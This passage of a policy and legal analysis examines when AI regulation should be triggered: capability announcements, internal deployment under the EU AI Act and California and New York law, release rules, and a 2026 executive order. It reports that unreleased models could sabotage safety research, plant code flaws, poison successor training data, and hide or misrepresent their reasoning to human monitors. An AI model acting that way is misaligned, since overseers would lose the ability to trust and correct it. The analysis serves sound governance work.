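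OpenAI published the proofs, so any competent mathematician could check them. Three former medallists graded them for OpenAI. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced the same score, awarded by the competition's own graders, which is better evidence that the proofs deserved the points. Even those graders confirmed only the answers, not how the model produced them.

The process matters for judging the capability, because a model that rarely finds a proof can look reliable if it makes enough attempts and can pick out the correct one. Outsiders could be confident that OpenAI had a system able to produce the proofs. But they could not find out how many attempts the model had made or how much computing it had used, so they could not tell how reliably or efficiently it could produce them.

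The announcement created no duty. OpenAI's framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, so a model could excel at mathematics without reaching any of its thresholds. The EU's duties for general-purpose models had not yet taken effect, and California had not yet passed SB 53. A regulator might still have wanted to know about the result, because better mathematical reasoning may carry over to AI research.

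### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose capabilities it said could "reshape cybersecurity". It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, whose partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Anthropic published a system card for the model even though it was not releasing the model to the public.

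The partners could check these claims far better than outsiders could check OpenAI's mathematics result. When a model reports a flaw in a company's own software, the company's engineers can try to reproduce it. If they succeed, the flaw is real whatever Anthropic's motives were. The partners weren't wholly disinterested, though, since Anthropic backed the programme with $100 million in credits for using the model (Carvão, 2026, *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*). Everyone else had to rely on the system card, the partners' statements and whatever flaws became public after repair.

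Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June, roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and the company was adding about 150 more organisations. The average of around 200 flaws per partner strongly suggests that the model was useful. It is weaker evidence of how far the model exceeded earlier ones, because the count also depends on how much code the partners searched and how much computing they used. A better comparison would give an older model the same code and amount of computing.

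Anthropic restricted access voluntarily; its announcement did not trigger any legal duty to do so. Giving the partners access may have counted as deployment to third parties under California's law, which requires a public report, but that duty would have come from the access, not the announcement. The announcement probably had more influence on politics. An executive order on government access to powerful models followed in June, but it was a new rule, not an existing one that the announcement triggered.

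### Liability to investors

A company that exaggerates in a blog post mostly risks embarrassment, but if it exaggerates to investors, it can be liable under US securities law. The main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, forbids false or misleading statements about material facts (roughly, those a reasonable investor would consider important) in connection with buying or selling shares. It applies to private companies too. In April 2025, US authorities charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud, alleging that he had told investors the app completed purchases with AI when people were doing nearly all of the work by hand. A blog post that misleads investors can also violate the rule, but shareholders in a private company who sue usually have to show that they relied on the post.

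The standard is stricter for the registration statement that a company files before first selling shares to the public. Buyers can sue the company over a material falsehood in it without proving an intent to deceive. Both leading American AI developers took steps in 2026 that would bring them under this standard. Anthropic disclosed on 1 June that it was moving towards a share offering, and OpenAI said a week later that it had filed confidential paperwork for one (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*).

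US law shields companies' forecasts from private lawsuits if they come with meaningful warnings. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the securities regulator, labels its projections "forward-looking statements", gives "expect" and "believe" as words that usually mark them, and warns readers not to rely on them unduly. This protection does not cover a company's initial public offering, so Anthropic's statement in its November filing that it expected its pace to double carried more legal risk than the same statement would in a later annual report. That added risk is some reason to take the statement seriously.

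Investor disclosures can also be more precise than publicity. OpenAI said in an October 2025 post that the revenue share would last until the panel verified AGI. The next day, Microsoft told investors that it would last "until AGI or through 2030", an end date that OpenAI's post had left out.

Securities law protects people who buy shares, and what matters to them may have little to do with danger. A model's ability to help with a biological weapon might barely affect revenue, while a modest improvement in its coding could move the share price. The law also imposes no general duty to disclose every important fact, so a company may often stay silent unless a specific rule requires disclosure or its silence makes its other statements misleading.

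California's SB 53 partly fills this gap by prohibiting frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The prohibition covers blog posts as well as filings. It would not cover OpenAI's olympiad claim, but a false assurance that a model could not help with a large cyberattack might well violate it.

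### Overclaiming and silence

Companies have reason to overstate a capability when an announcement brings investment, customers or contract rights, and to say nothing when it brings duties. Suppose regulators think there is a 20% chance that a company has a capability. If companies with the capability always announce it and companies without it falsely announce it 30% of the time, an announcement raises the estimate to about 45%. If the threat of lawsuits cuts that 30% rate to 5%, an announcement raises the estimate to about 83%.

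Suppose an announcement triggers expensive duties, so that only a fifth of the companies with the capability announce it, and no company without it claims to have it. An announcement then proves that a company has the capability, but silence lowers the estimated probability only from 20% to about 17%. A rule that relied on announcements would miss 80% of the companies it was meant to cover, and the candid ones would bear all the cost.

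The same company can face both incentives at once, because different audiences use different definitions. When OpenAI's executives discussed declaring AGI on the basis of a coding agent, the company had not rated any of its models High for self-improvement. These positions are consistent, since a model can write excellent code without being much help with research. But a company in that position can truthfully describe its model in grander terms to a business partner than to a regulator. Regulators could make this harder by requiring developers to report any capability claim they make to investors or contract partners and explain how it fits their safety findings.

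Announcements are more believable when the company also gives something up. OpenAI paused some of its own work alongside its August warning about Astra. Anthropic gave up general sales of Mythos Preview, at least for a time. Anthropic's case is less clear-cut, because the restriction also drew publicity to the model and to the company's caution less than two months before it disclosed its plans to sell shares. The flaws that partners reproduced are better evidence of the model's capability than the decision to restrict sales.

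### An announcement as grounds for questions

An announcement is much more useful as a reason to ask for evidence than as proof of a capability. A regulator learns from it which company to ask, and a request for documents is a small enough burden that a false alarm does little harm. If the company exaggerated, it can say so, though its reputation will suffer somewhat.

After a result like the olympiad one, a regulator could ask how many attempts the model made, how much computing each attempt used, whether anyone helped it choose its answers, and which dangerous capabilities the company had tested in the same version. For Mythos Preview, it could ask for a sample of confirmed flaws and for older models' results on the same software. It could also ask when staff first saw the capability and what they had used the model for since, because a company may announce a capability months after it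 appears.

A company should have to answer when a regulator asks, whether or not it has announced anything. Otherwise it could avoid the questions by keeping quiet. Under this rule, regulators would need reasons to ask other than an announcement, such as a large training run, a report from an outside tester or a warning from an employee.

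## Models used only inside the company

A regulator would have the most questions about a model that a company has neither announced nor released. A company can use such a model for a long time. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal analysis for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public could use it.

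### What an unreleased model can do

A model used inside a company often has fewer restrictions than the public version will have. Kwon and Casper (2026) note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. Some in-house systems can also change experimental code, launch training runs and call on other AI systems.

Models used only inside a company can also affect later models. Anthropic reported that its staff were on average four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's researchers used its coding agent Codex to monitor and debug a training run for Codex itself. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) write that if such a model had harmful aims or an attacker had tampered with it, it could distort safety research, put hidden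 flaws into code or poison its successor's training data. This could harm the public even if no one outside the company had used the model.

A model's weights can be stolen as soon as training ends, even if the model is never released, and a model that speeds up research may be worth more than anything the company sells. Kwon and Casper argue that competition discourages companies from protecting such a model properly, because isolated networks and strict access controls cost money and slow the work down.

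By November 2026, the gap between internal and public models had become a practical problem. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

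The sources were anonymous and gave no test results that outsiders could check. But there is public evidence that the unreleased models are very capable, since an Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed pre-training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. A rule that applies only at release doesn't cover a model that a company judges too dangerous to release.

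### Whether the EU AI Act applies

The AI Act does not explicitly mention internal deployment. Whether the Act covers it depends partly on the difference between a model and an AI system, which is a model combined with the software and tools that let people use it. Under Article 2(1), the Act covers systems that a provider places on the market or "puts into service", which includes supplying a system for the provider's own use in the Union. For general-purpose models, the article mentions only placing them on the market. The duties to evaluate a powerful model and protect its weights are in the rules for models.

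The Act also has two exclusions for research. One of them, Article 2(8), covers research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. Pistillo reads this period as ending at any deployment, internal or external, so the exclusion would end when staff started using the system for its intended work. It is unclear how much of the earlier planning and training the exclusion covers.

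Article 2(6) excludes models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo argues that this exclusion does not cover research aimed at products, and borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law. Under that law, scientific research involves less than a tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions, while scaling up production counts as product research. By analogy, the exclusion would cover a small model that researchers train to misbehave so they can study it, but not one that improves the training of the next commercial model. The analogy is loose, because scientific projects can also be huge, as Pistillo acknowledges of the Large Hadron Collider, and a new learning method can start as science and end up in a product.

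Pistillo's main argument that the Act covers internal models relies on Recital 97, an explanatory passage. Under the recital, if a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. Staff can do little with weights alone, so a company that wants a model to run experiments builds it into a system with access to files, tools and computing power. Once staff use that system, the company has put it into service. Kwon and Casper accept this argument and conclude that the Act would cover most models in operational use inside companies.

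However, the same recital lifts the duties when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes", provided these are not essential for supplying a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes this carve-out in a footnote but does not answer it. Pistillo also cites the Commission's guidelines as support for wide coverage, since they give use for "internal processes" as an example of placing a model on the market. But the full example, as the law firm Freshfields reproduces it, is limited to processes that are essential for a product or service or that affect people's rights in the Union, so it supports a much narrower claim.

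A court might also give Recital 97 little weight, since recitals cannot override a law's articles. Pistillo uses this principle to reject a reading of another recital, but the principle also weakens the argument from Recital 97. Without Recital 97, both the carve-out and the rule that treats a model in an in-house system as placed on the market would disappear. Pistillo suggests that using a model in the company's own business could itself count as "placing on the market", but accepts that this would leave almost no difference between that and "putting into service".

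The Act might also not apply if an American developer restricts a model to staff in California. Pistillo replies that the Act covers systems whose output people use in the EU, such as a research system in California that sends results to colleagues in Paris. But that provision refers to systems, so it is less certain whether the Act covers the model itself.

Under the Commission's interpretation, much depends on the word "essential". Elon Musk has said that Grok, his company's model, will read every post on X to choose what users see. Such a model would be essential to the service even if users could never talk to it. Coding is harder to classify. Anthropic's chief executive said in 2025 that AI wrote about 90% of the company's code. If a single unreleased model wrote that much of a chatbot's code, the Commission could reasonably call it essential, though the company might reply that engineers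 or an older model could do the work more slowly. A model that only designs training methods for its successor is further from any current service. The carve-out therefore most clearly covers models used to build more powerful ones, and that use is one of the main reasons to worry about internal models.

The same question would arise under an arrangement Mills describes, in which companies keep their strongest models in-house and offer outsiders access through specialised products. If the in-house model answers customers' requests, it is part of a system on the market and the Act covers it. If it only helped write the product's code, the company could still argue that the carve-out applies.

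The rules are clearer for a model that a company intends to release, because signatories to the EU Code of Practice must manage its risks during development. But they have to send the Commission a detailed report only when they place the model on the market. According to Kwon and Casper, for a model used only inside the company, the Commission would mainly see the company's general safety framework and reports of serious incidents.

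It is also unclear whether the AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission of a model it never intends to release, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, published by the Commission, states that providers must give notice when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and does not mention release. But the Commission's answers on the guidelines refer to models that are "to be placed on the EU market".

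### California and New York

California's SB 53 explicitly covers internal use. Developers must publish a report on a model only when they give outsiders access, but large developers have other duties that do not depend on release. In their published frameworks, they must explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must review their assessments when they decide to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". They must also regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of risk from internal use.

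These summaries could alert the state to a model that no one outside the company knows about. They are confidential, and Kwon and Casper point out that they need not include test data or methods, so the state must largely trust the company's description. According to the text on the legal site Counsel Stack, the state may pass incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor and federal authorities, but that provision does not mention the internal-use summaries, so they may not reach those bodies. The annual report to the legislature, first due on 1 January 2027 according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, covers critical safety incidents, so legislators may learn about an internal model only after an incident.

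New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day. Governor Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the act requires the same kind of framework as California's law and that incident reports must state whether the incident involved internal use.

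Kwon and Casper, writing two months before the act's final signing, also found that it would require developers to send the state quarterly summaries of risk from internal use. Large developers would have to register before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York, and renew every two years. They would have to report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. But the act would lack whistleblower protections like those in California's law, and it would cover only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. The state would learn from registration which companies to ask about their models, but not which models those companies have.

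Neither law defines "extensively". Suppose 40 of a company's 4,000 employees use a model that writes half of the new code for training its successor. Use by 1% of staff hardly sounds extensive, but the successor depends heavily on the model's work. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, so the department may be able to settle the question there.

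### Three gaps and the proposed remedies

Kwon and Casper compared these laws and a US Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, and found three gaps. One is unclear scope, meaning doubt about whether internal use triggers any duty. The Senate bill would require developers to hand over code, training data and weights on request, but its ban on non-compliant deployment applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody. A company could ignore the requests for years without facing that ban, as long as it kept the model in its custody.

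The second gap is that assessments go out of date. A company with customers has some reason to keep a product stable between versions, but it can retrain an internal model every week, connect it to new tools, and split it into variants that develop separately. Suppose each weekly update raises the model's output by 4%, which the company reasonably considers immaterial. After a 13-week quarter, output has grown by about 67% (1.04¹³ ≈ 1.67). California and New York let companies set their own criteria for when a change is large enough to disclose. The EU Code requires an update when capabilities change materially, but this also relies on the provider's judgement.

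The third gap is missing information. Outsiders can't examine an internal model as customers, researchers and competitors do a released one. Regulators may need a company's documents to find out whether the law covers it, but they can often demand those documents only if they already know it does.

Kwon and Casper set out several remedies without recommending any particular one. The table gives the main options and their costs.

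| Remedy | Gap it addresses | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Duties based on what a system does, such as work the company relies on or access to sensitive infrastructure | Unclear scope | Regulators depend on the company's account of how it uses the system |
| A limit on cumulative inference compute | Unclear scope | Can include harmless systems and miss dangerous ones |
| A new assessment after a worrying test result, a new high-stakes use or a pattern of incidents | Outdated assessments | Complex to run; criteria need updating, and companies may train models to pass |
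| Continuous logs, automated monitoring and periodic inspections | Outdated assessments | A heavier burden on companies; inspectors need technical expertise |
| Confidential reports that include test data and methods | Missing information | Government needs secure facilities and expert staff |
| Fines scaled to revenue, a ban on release until the company complies, or personal liability for executives who lie | Weak enforcement of any rule | Someone must first detect the violation, often a whistleblower |

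The limit on inference compute, the computing a model uses to answer or do work, is the easiest of these to express as a number. Suppose the duties begin once a model has used 10²⁴ operations on inference. A model like Llama 3.1 405B uses about 8.1 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so it would reach the limit after about 1.2 trillion tokens. If 2,000 employees each ran agents that processed 10 million tokens a day, the model would reach the limit in about two months. A small experiment that runs an 8-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens would use less than a 60,000th of the limit.

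A limit on a model's total inference compute would leave most research unaffected and cap how much work the model could do before the company had to meet the security rules. But it would not measure danger directly. DeepSeek-V3 uses far fewer parameters per token than Llama, so it would take almost two years to reach the limit under the same workload, even though the two models scored about the same on a broad test of knowledge. The rule would also have to add up the use of all variants of a model, or a company could restart the count with each new one. Counting safety tests, which also use inference compute, would discourage testing, but exempting them would give companies a reason to describe ordinary work as testing.

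Mills' sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for human monitors. Logs would still record what these models did, but inspectors could rely less on the models' explanations.

### What companies require of themselves

Anthropic's Risk Reports, due every three to six months, cover all models the company has publicly deployed as of a date up to 30 days before publication. They cover an internal model only if Anthropic determines that it could pose risks from high-stakes misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report. High-stakes misalignment means a trusted AI system sabotaging important work. At a minimum, Anthropic must include any internal model it deploys for "large-scale, fully autonomous research".

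The criteria for internal models do not mention chemical or biological weapons. If an unreleased model improved only at designing pathogens, Anthropic could leave it out of its reports until release. Omitting these weapons makes some sense because Anthropic's staff are a much smaller group than the public, but it gives little weight to the risk of theft.

Between Risk Reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds than any model it has already analysed publicly. Suppose it publishes a report on 31 January that describes the situation as of 1 January, and it starts using a much stronger model internally on 2 January. The next report could come as late as 31 July, after the model has been in use for 210 days. If Anthropic determines on 1 March that the model poses significantly greater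 risks, the separate analysis is due by 31 March, but without such a determination the 30-day period never starts.

The rule for autonomous research is stronger because it depends on what the company does with the model. But Anthropic does not define "large-scale" or "fully autonomous", and the policy doesn't specify whether such use also triggers the 30-day deadline or only requires Anthropic to cover the model in the next regular report. These rules require Anthropic to publish information, which it can do after it has started using the model. Its Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant deployment decisions, and each Risk Report must discuss decisions to use such models internally made since the last one.

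OpenAI and Google DeepMind have some requirements that apply before internal use. OpenAI's April 2025 framework can cover an important agent that the company deploys only internally. If the agent is a substantial advance in capability, it needs the usual safeguards for its level before staff start using it. Google's framework concentrates on external deployment, but in September 2025 the company extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its critical levels for AI research. Each company still decides for itself whether an agent is important enough or a deployment is large enough for these requirements to apply.

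### Ways to avoid an internal trigger

A company could easily avoid a rule that exempts research by describing operational work as research. For example, engineers could use a model to write code for the next day's training and record the work as an experiment in AI coding. That description would not be false, because the company would learn something from the work. Charnock and colleagues propose a definition under which this label would not matter. They count a model as internally deployed if it does "privileged tasks" that materially shape the company's AI research, development or infrastructure. These tasks include producing training data, testing models and doing safety research. The definition also sensibly includes models that the public can use, because one with access to the company's training systems could do great damage there.

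A company can also avoid setting a deployment date. For example, ten researchers might try a model, then a hundred might adopt it, and eventually the training process might depend on it, without anyone deciding on a particular day to deploy it. A rule could avoid this problem by applying from a recorded event, such as the first day the model can change code that other staff rely on.

A company that improves a model continuously can treat each update as minor, as in the example of 4% a week. Regulators could require the company to measure changes from the last full assessment instead of the last version. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies report test scores after every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They also suggest that companies disclose how long models work without human direction and what share of changes to the training process a human expert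 reviews. These figures could show growing reliance on a model even if its test scores stayed the same.

When the deadline for publishing runs from a formal determination, as at Anthropic, a company can postpone publication by delaying the determination. Staff might see worrying results in March, order more tests in April and reach a formal conclusion in June, which would give them until July to publish. The extra tests might be justified, so an outsider would find it hard to prove that the company was stalling. It would be better to set the deadline from the first result that prompted further investigation and let the company publish a provisional analysis. Anthropic's automatic rule for autonomous research avoids part of the problem, but a company could have an employee approve the model's plan each morning and argue that the research was no longer "fully" autonomous.

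Employees are the people most likely to notice when a model used inside the company goes unreported. California's whistleblower protections cover staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who sees an "experimental" model running the training process may not be covered. Anthropic shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, some of whom might notice if a model were missing from them.

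### The cost to research and trade secrets

Companies can reasonably object that development produces many unfinished models, and that having to assess every one before use would slow research for little benefit. Kwon and Casper accept that a badly drawn line could burden legitimate experiments. These concerns mainly support a high threshold. A model that does autonomous research on a large scale already uses a lot of expensive computing, so a report on it would add little to the cost. Requiring a regulator's approval before any internal use would be a much heavier burden, especially since staff may need to use a model to find out what it can do.

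Trade secrets are a stronger objection. Charnock and colleagues concede that figures on how a company divides its computing could reveal its strategy or an unannounced training run. Evidence of a shift towards internal use could also push competitors to speed up their own research. Details of safeguards might help attackers or a misaligned model evade them. They propose publishing only general summaries, delaying some information, and giving the sensitive parts to regulators or to auditors bound by confidentiality agreements.

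Companies already allow some outside checks of their internal systems. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. This suggests that outsiders can do useful checks without publishing the company's methods, though one exercise with the company's consent doesn't prove that a mandatory system would work. Nuclear regulators go further. Their inspectors at power plants can see monitoring data in real time.

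A government office that held detailed confidential reports on every company's unreleased models would be an obvious target for spies. California reduces this risk by asking only for summaries, but that makes it harder for the state to check their accuracy.

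## Release to customers and the public

Many of the difficulties of regulating internal use go away once a company releases a model. Customers can see that the model exists, the launch has a date, and anyone can check whether the company has published the required documents. Release also lets outsiders misuse a model without stealing it first. Governments have more leverage at release because a company can earn little from a model until customers can use it in some form. For these reasons, release is the most common trigger event.

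Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that California's SB 53 relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

### The legal tests

SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination ...", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The definition sets no minimum number of users and does not mention payment, so one non-paying customer is enough. It excludes access whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company that asks a biosecurity firm to test whether its model helps with pathogens has therefore not deployed the model, but it probably has if the firm then starts using the model to screen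 DNA orders from the firm's own customers.

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report must include basic product information, such as the release date, languages, intended uses and general restrictions. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took to follow their safety frameworks. A system card with this information is enough. The developer may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must keep the full text for five years.

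New York's RAISE Act will impose almost the same duty from January 2027. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's definition of "deploy", its exception for evaluation and its requirements for what the report must contain. The amendments cut the maximum civil penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster. Companies that only host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine explains, so a cloud company that offers someone else's model does not have to produce its own report.

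The EU takes its test for release from product law. Article 3 of the AI Act defines "placing on the market" as making a model available on the Union market for the first time. "Making available" means supplying the model for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Offering a model through an online interface or as a free download can qualify.

The word "first" means that this event happens only once for each model. Because the Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, most later versions do not trigger it again. The event must also happen on the Union market. A company that launches in the United States in March and in Europe in June has three extra months before the European deadline, although people elsewhere could use the model to attack European targets from March. CSIS's *Toward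 a Federal Framework* notes that disagreements over definitions and scope can seem small but have often seriously obstructed legislation.

| Question | California and New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as release? | Making the model available to a third party | First supplying it on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity |
| Does access for outside testers count? | No, if the primary purpose is development or evaluation | The definition has no explicit exception, but the Act's exclusion for testing before release may apply |
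| Do later versions count? | Yes, if "substantially modified" | Usually not, if they come from the same pre-training run |
| Who receives the safety report? | The public, on the developer's website | The Commission, from companies that signed the Code of Practice |

### The June 2026 executive order

No federal statute in the United States sets a similar duty, but on 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which creates a voluntary procedure for the period before release. The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out these steps:

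1. Within 60 days, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models.
2. The government sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes this decision after consulting other officials.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold.
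4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

The order states that nothing in this section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models.

The order counts the 30 days back from release to the trusted partners, although Fortune (2026) described them as coming before "broader release". If those partners get the model two weeks before everyone else, the government could get it 44 days before the public. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could hand over a model one day before its partners get it and still follow the order. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

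The order therefore combines two trigger events. A test result makes a model "covered", and a planned release determines when the government gets access. Keeping the benchmark classified makes it harder for developers to train their models to do well or badly on it, but it also prevents them from working out for themselves whether a model is over the threshold. They have to ask, and the order sets no penalty for not asking.

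Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" but stresses how much machinery it creates, including a pre-release review window that the government manages. Outsiders cannot easily judge how voluntary the procedure is in practice, because the administration has kept the details secret. It reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed several things that outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does prevent such sharing, American companies might be unable to let testers abroad examine a model before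 release.

### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6 before the framework existed. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, citing security concerns, had asked the company to restrict the model to a small group of partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The next day, OpenAI gave about 20 companies a preview of the model's three versions, of which Sol was the most powerful.

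Accounts of the government's role differ slightly. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) says the government approved the companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says only that OpenAI had told the government which companies were participating. OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer. It said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

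No existing rule required the restriction. OpenAI said Sol was below the Critical level in its own framework and was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out complete attacks. The government's benchmark was not due until August. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation did additional testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

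Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited a source who said the administration had given OpenAI permission. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that the procedure amounts to licensing. Its main evidence is that the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two weeks before OpenAI agreed to the restriction. This could plausibly have influenced OpenAI, whose chief executive called the limited launch "bad news" and said the company had planned open access. But the think tank has no direct evidence of a threat, and OpenAI described its decision as voluntary. A formal licence might have been easier for OpenAI to deal with, since it would normally come with written criteria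 and a way to appeal. The think tank wants Congress to consider giving presidents a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review.

### Previews, trusted partners and updates

GPT-5.6 had two possible release dates, 26 June, when a preview began, and 9 July. Under California's definition, the first probably counts, because third parties could use the model from that day. The definition makes an exception for access whose primary purpose is development or evaluation. OpenAI said it would continue testing during the preview, but it presented the preview as the first stage of a launch.

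If a preview counts as deployment, the developer must publish its report earlier. But SB 53 does not clearly require another report when the developer opens the same model to everyone. Suppose a company considers a model's risk acceptable because only 20 vetted businesses can use it. If millions of people get access two weeks later, the published assessment may still be based on use by those 20 businesses. The law could avoid this by requiring each report to specify the widest release its conclusions cover.

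The trusted partners that received Claude Mythos Preview may have given Anthropic useful feedback, but their main purpose was presumably to protect their own software, so their access would count as deployment under California law. The first stage of the federal order's procedure, government testing, fits California's exception for evaluation. The second stage, in which trusted partners use the model to protect critical infrastructure, probably does not. A developer could therefore have to publish a report under California law weeks before the public gets the model, though it could redact details that would endanger national security.

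SB 53 requires a report for a new or "substantially modified" model, whatever the developer calls the version, but defines neither term. Large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they decide that a modification is substantial, so each company writes its own test. Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less don't have to publish a framework, so outsiders may never learn what test they use.

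As with models used internally, small updates can add up. Suppose a developer treats a gain of ten percentage points on a hacking test as substantial, but compares each update only with the previous one. If each monthly update added nine points, the model's score would rise from 40% to 94% in six months without a new report.

Some improvements do not change the model. OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 with an "ultra" mode, which splits work among several AI agents. If a developer added a similar mode to a model already on sale, customers might succeed at much harder tasks with the same weights. SB 53's definition covers only training and later changes to the model, so the developer could argue that a new mode requires no report. This gap is serious because tools and repeated attempts can greatly raise test scores.

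### Late, missing and disputed reports

Before SB 53, American companies largely decided for themselves when a release required a safety report. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 without a model card, the document it usually publishes to describe a model and its safety tests. Google said that it had tested the model for safety, but that the release was experimental and it would publish the card when the model became generally available. It published one about three weeks after the launch, before general availability in June. Under California's current definition, Google would have owed a report on the first day, even for an experimental release, if the model was large enough for the law to cover.

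OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying that the model did not need a separate one because it was not a frontier model. This is reasonable if a company has already assessed a more capable model, but it lets the company decide which of its models count as frontier. SB 53 instead bases the requirement on training compute, so only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations need a report, regardless of how capable they are compared with the company's other models.

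The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 concerned what OpenAI had to do before release. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity, and its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) is dated 5 February. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a watchdog called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken this rule. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

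OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had concluded from proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. The company acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

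OpenAI's reading of its framework may be correct, but the company applied different standards of proof to cybersecurity and autonomy. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that capability, but relied on proxy tests to conclude that the model lacked autonomy. The timing is also awkward, because OpenAI explained its interpretation in the safety report released with the model. SB 53 gives a company 30 days to publish and justify a material change to its framework, but this duty would not apply if OpenAI only clarified the existing wording.

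The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public ruling has settled the dispute. A release date can establish when a company must follow its framework, but a court may still have to decide what the framework requires.

### Harm before release

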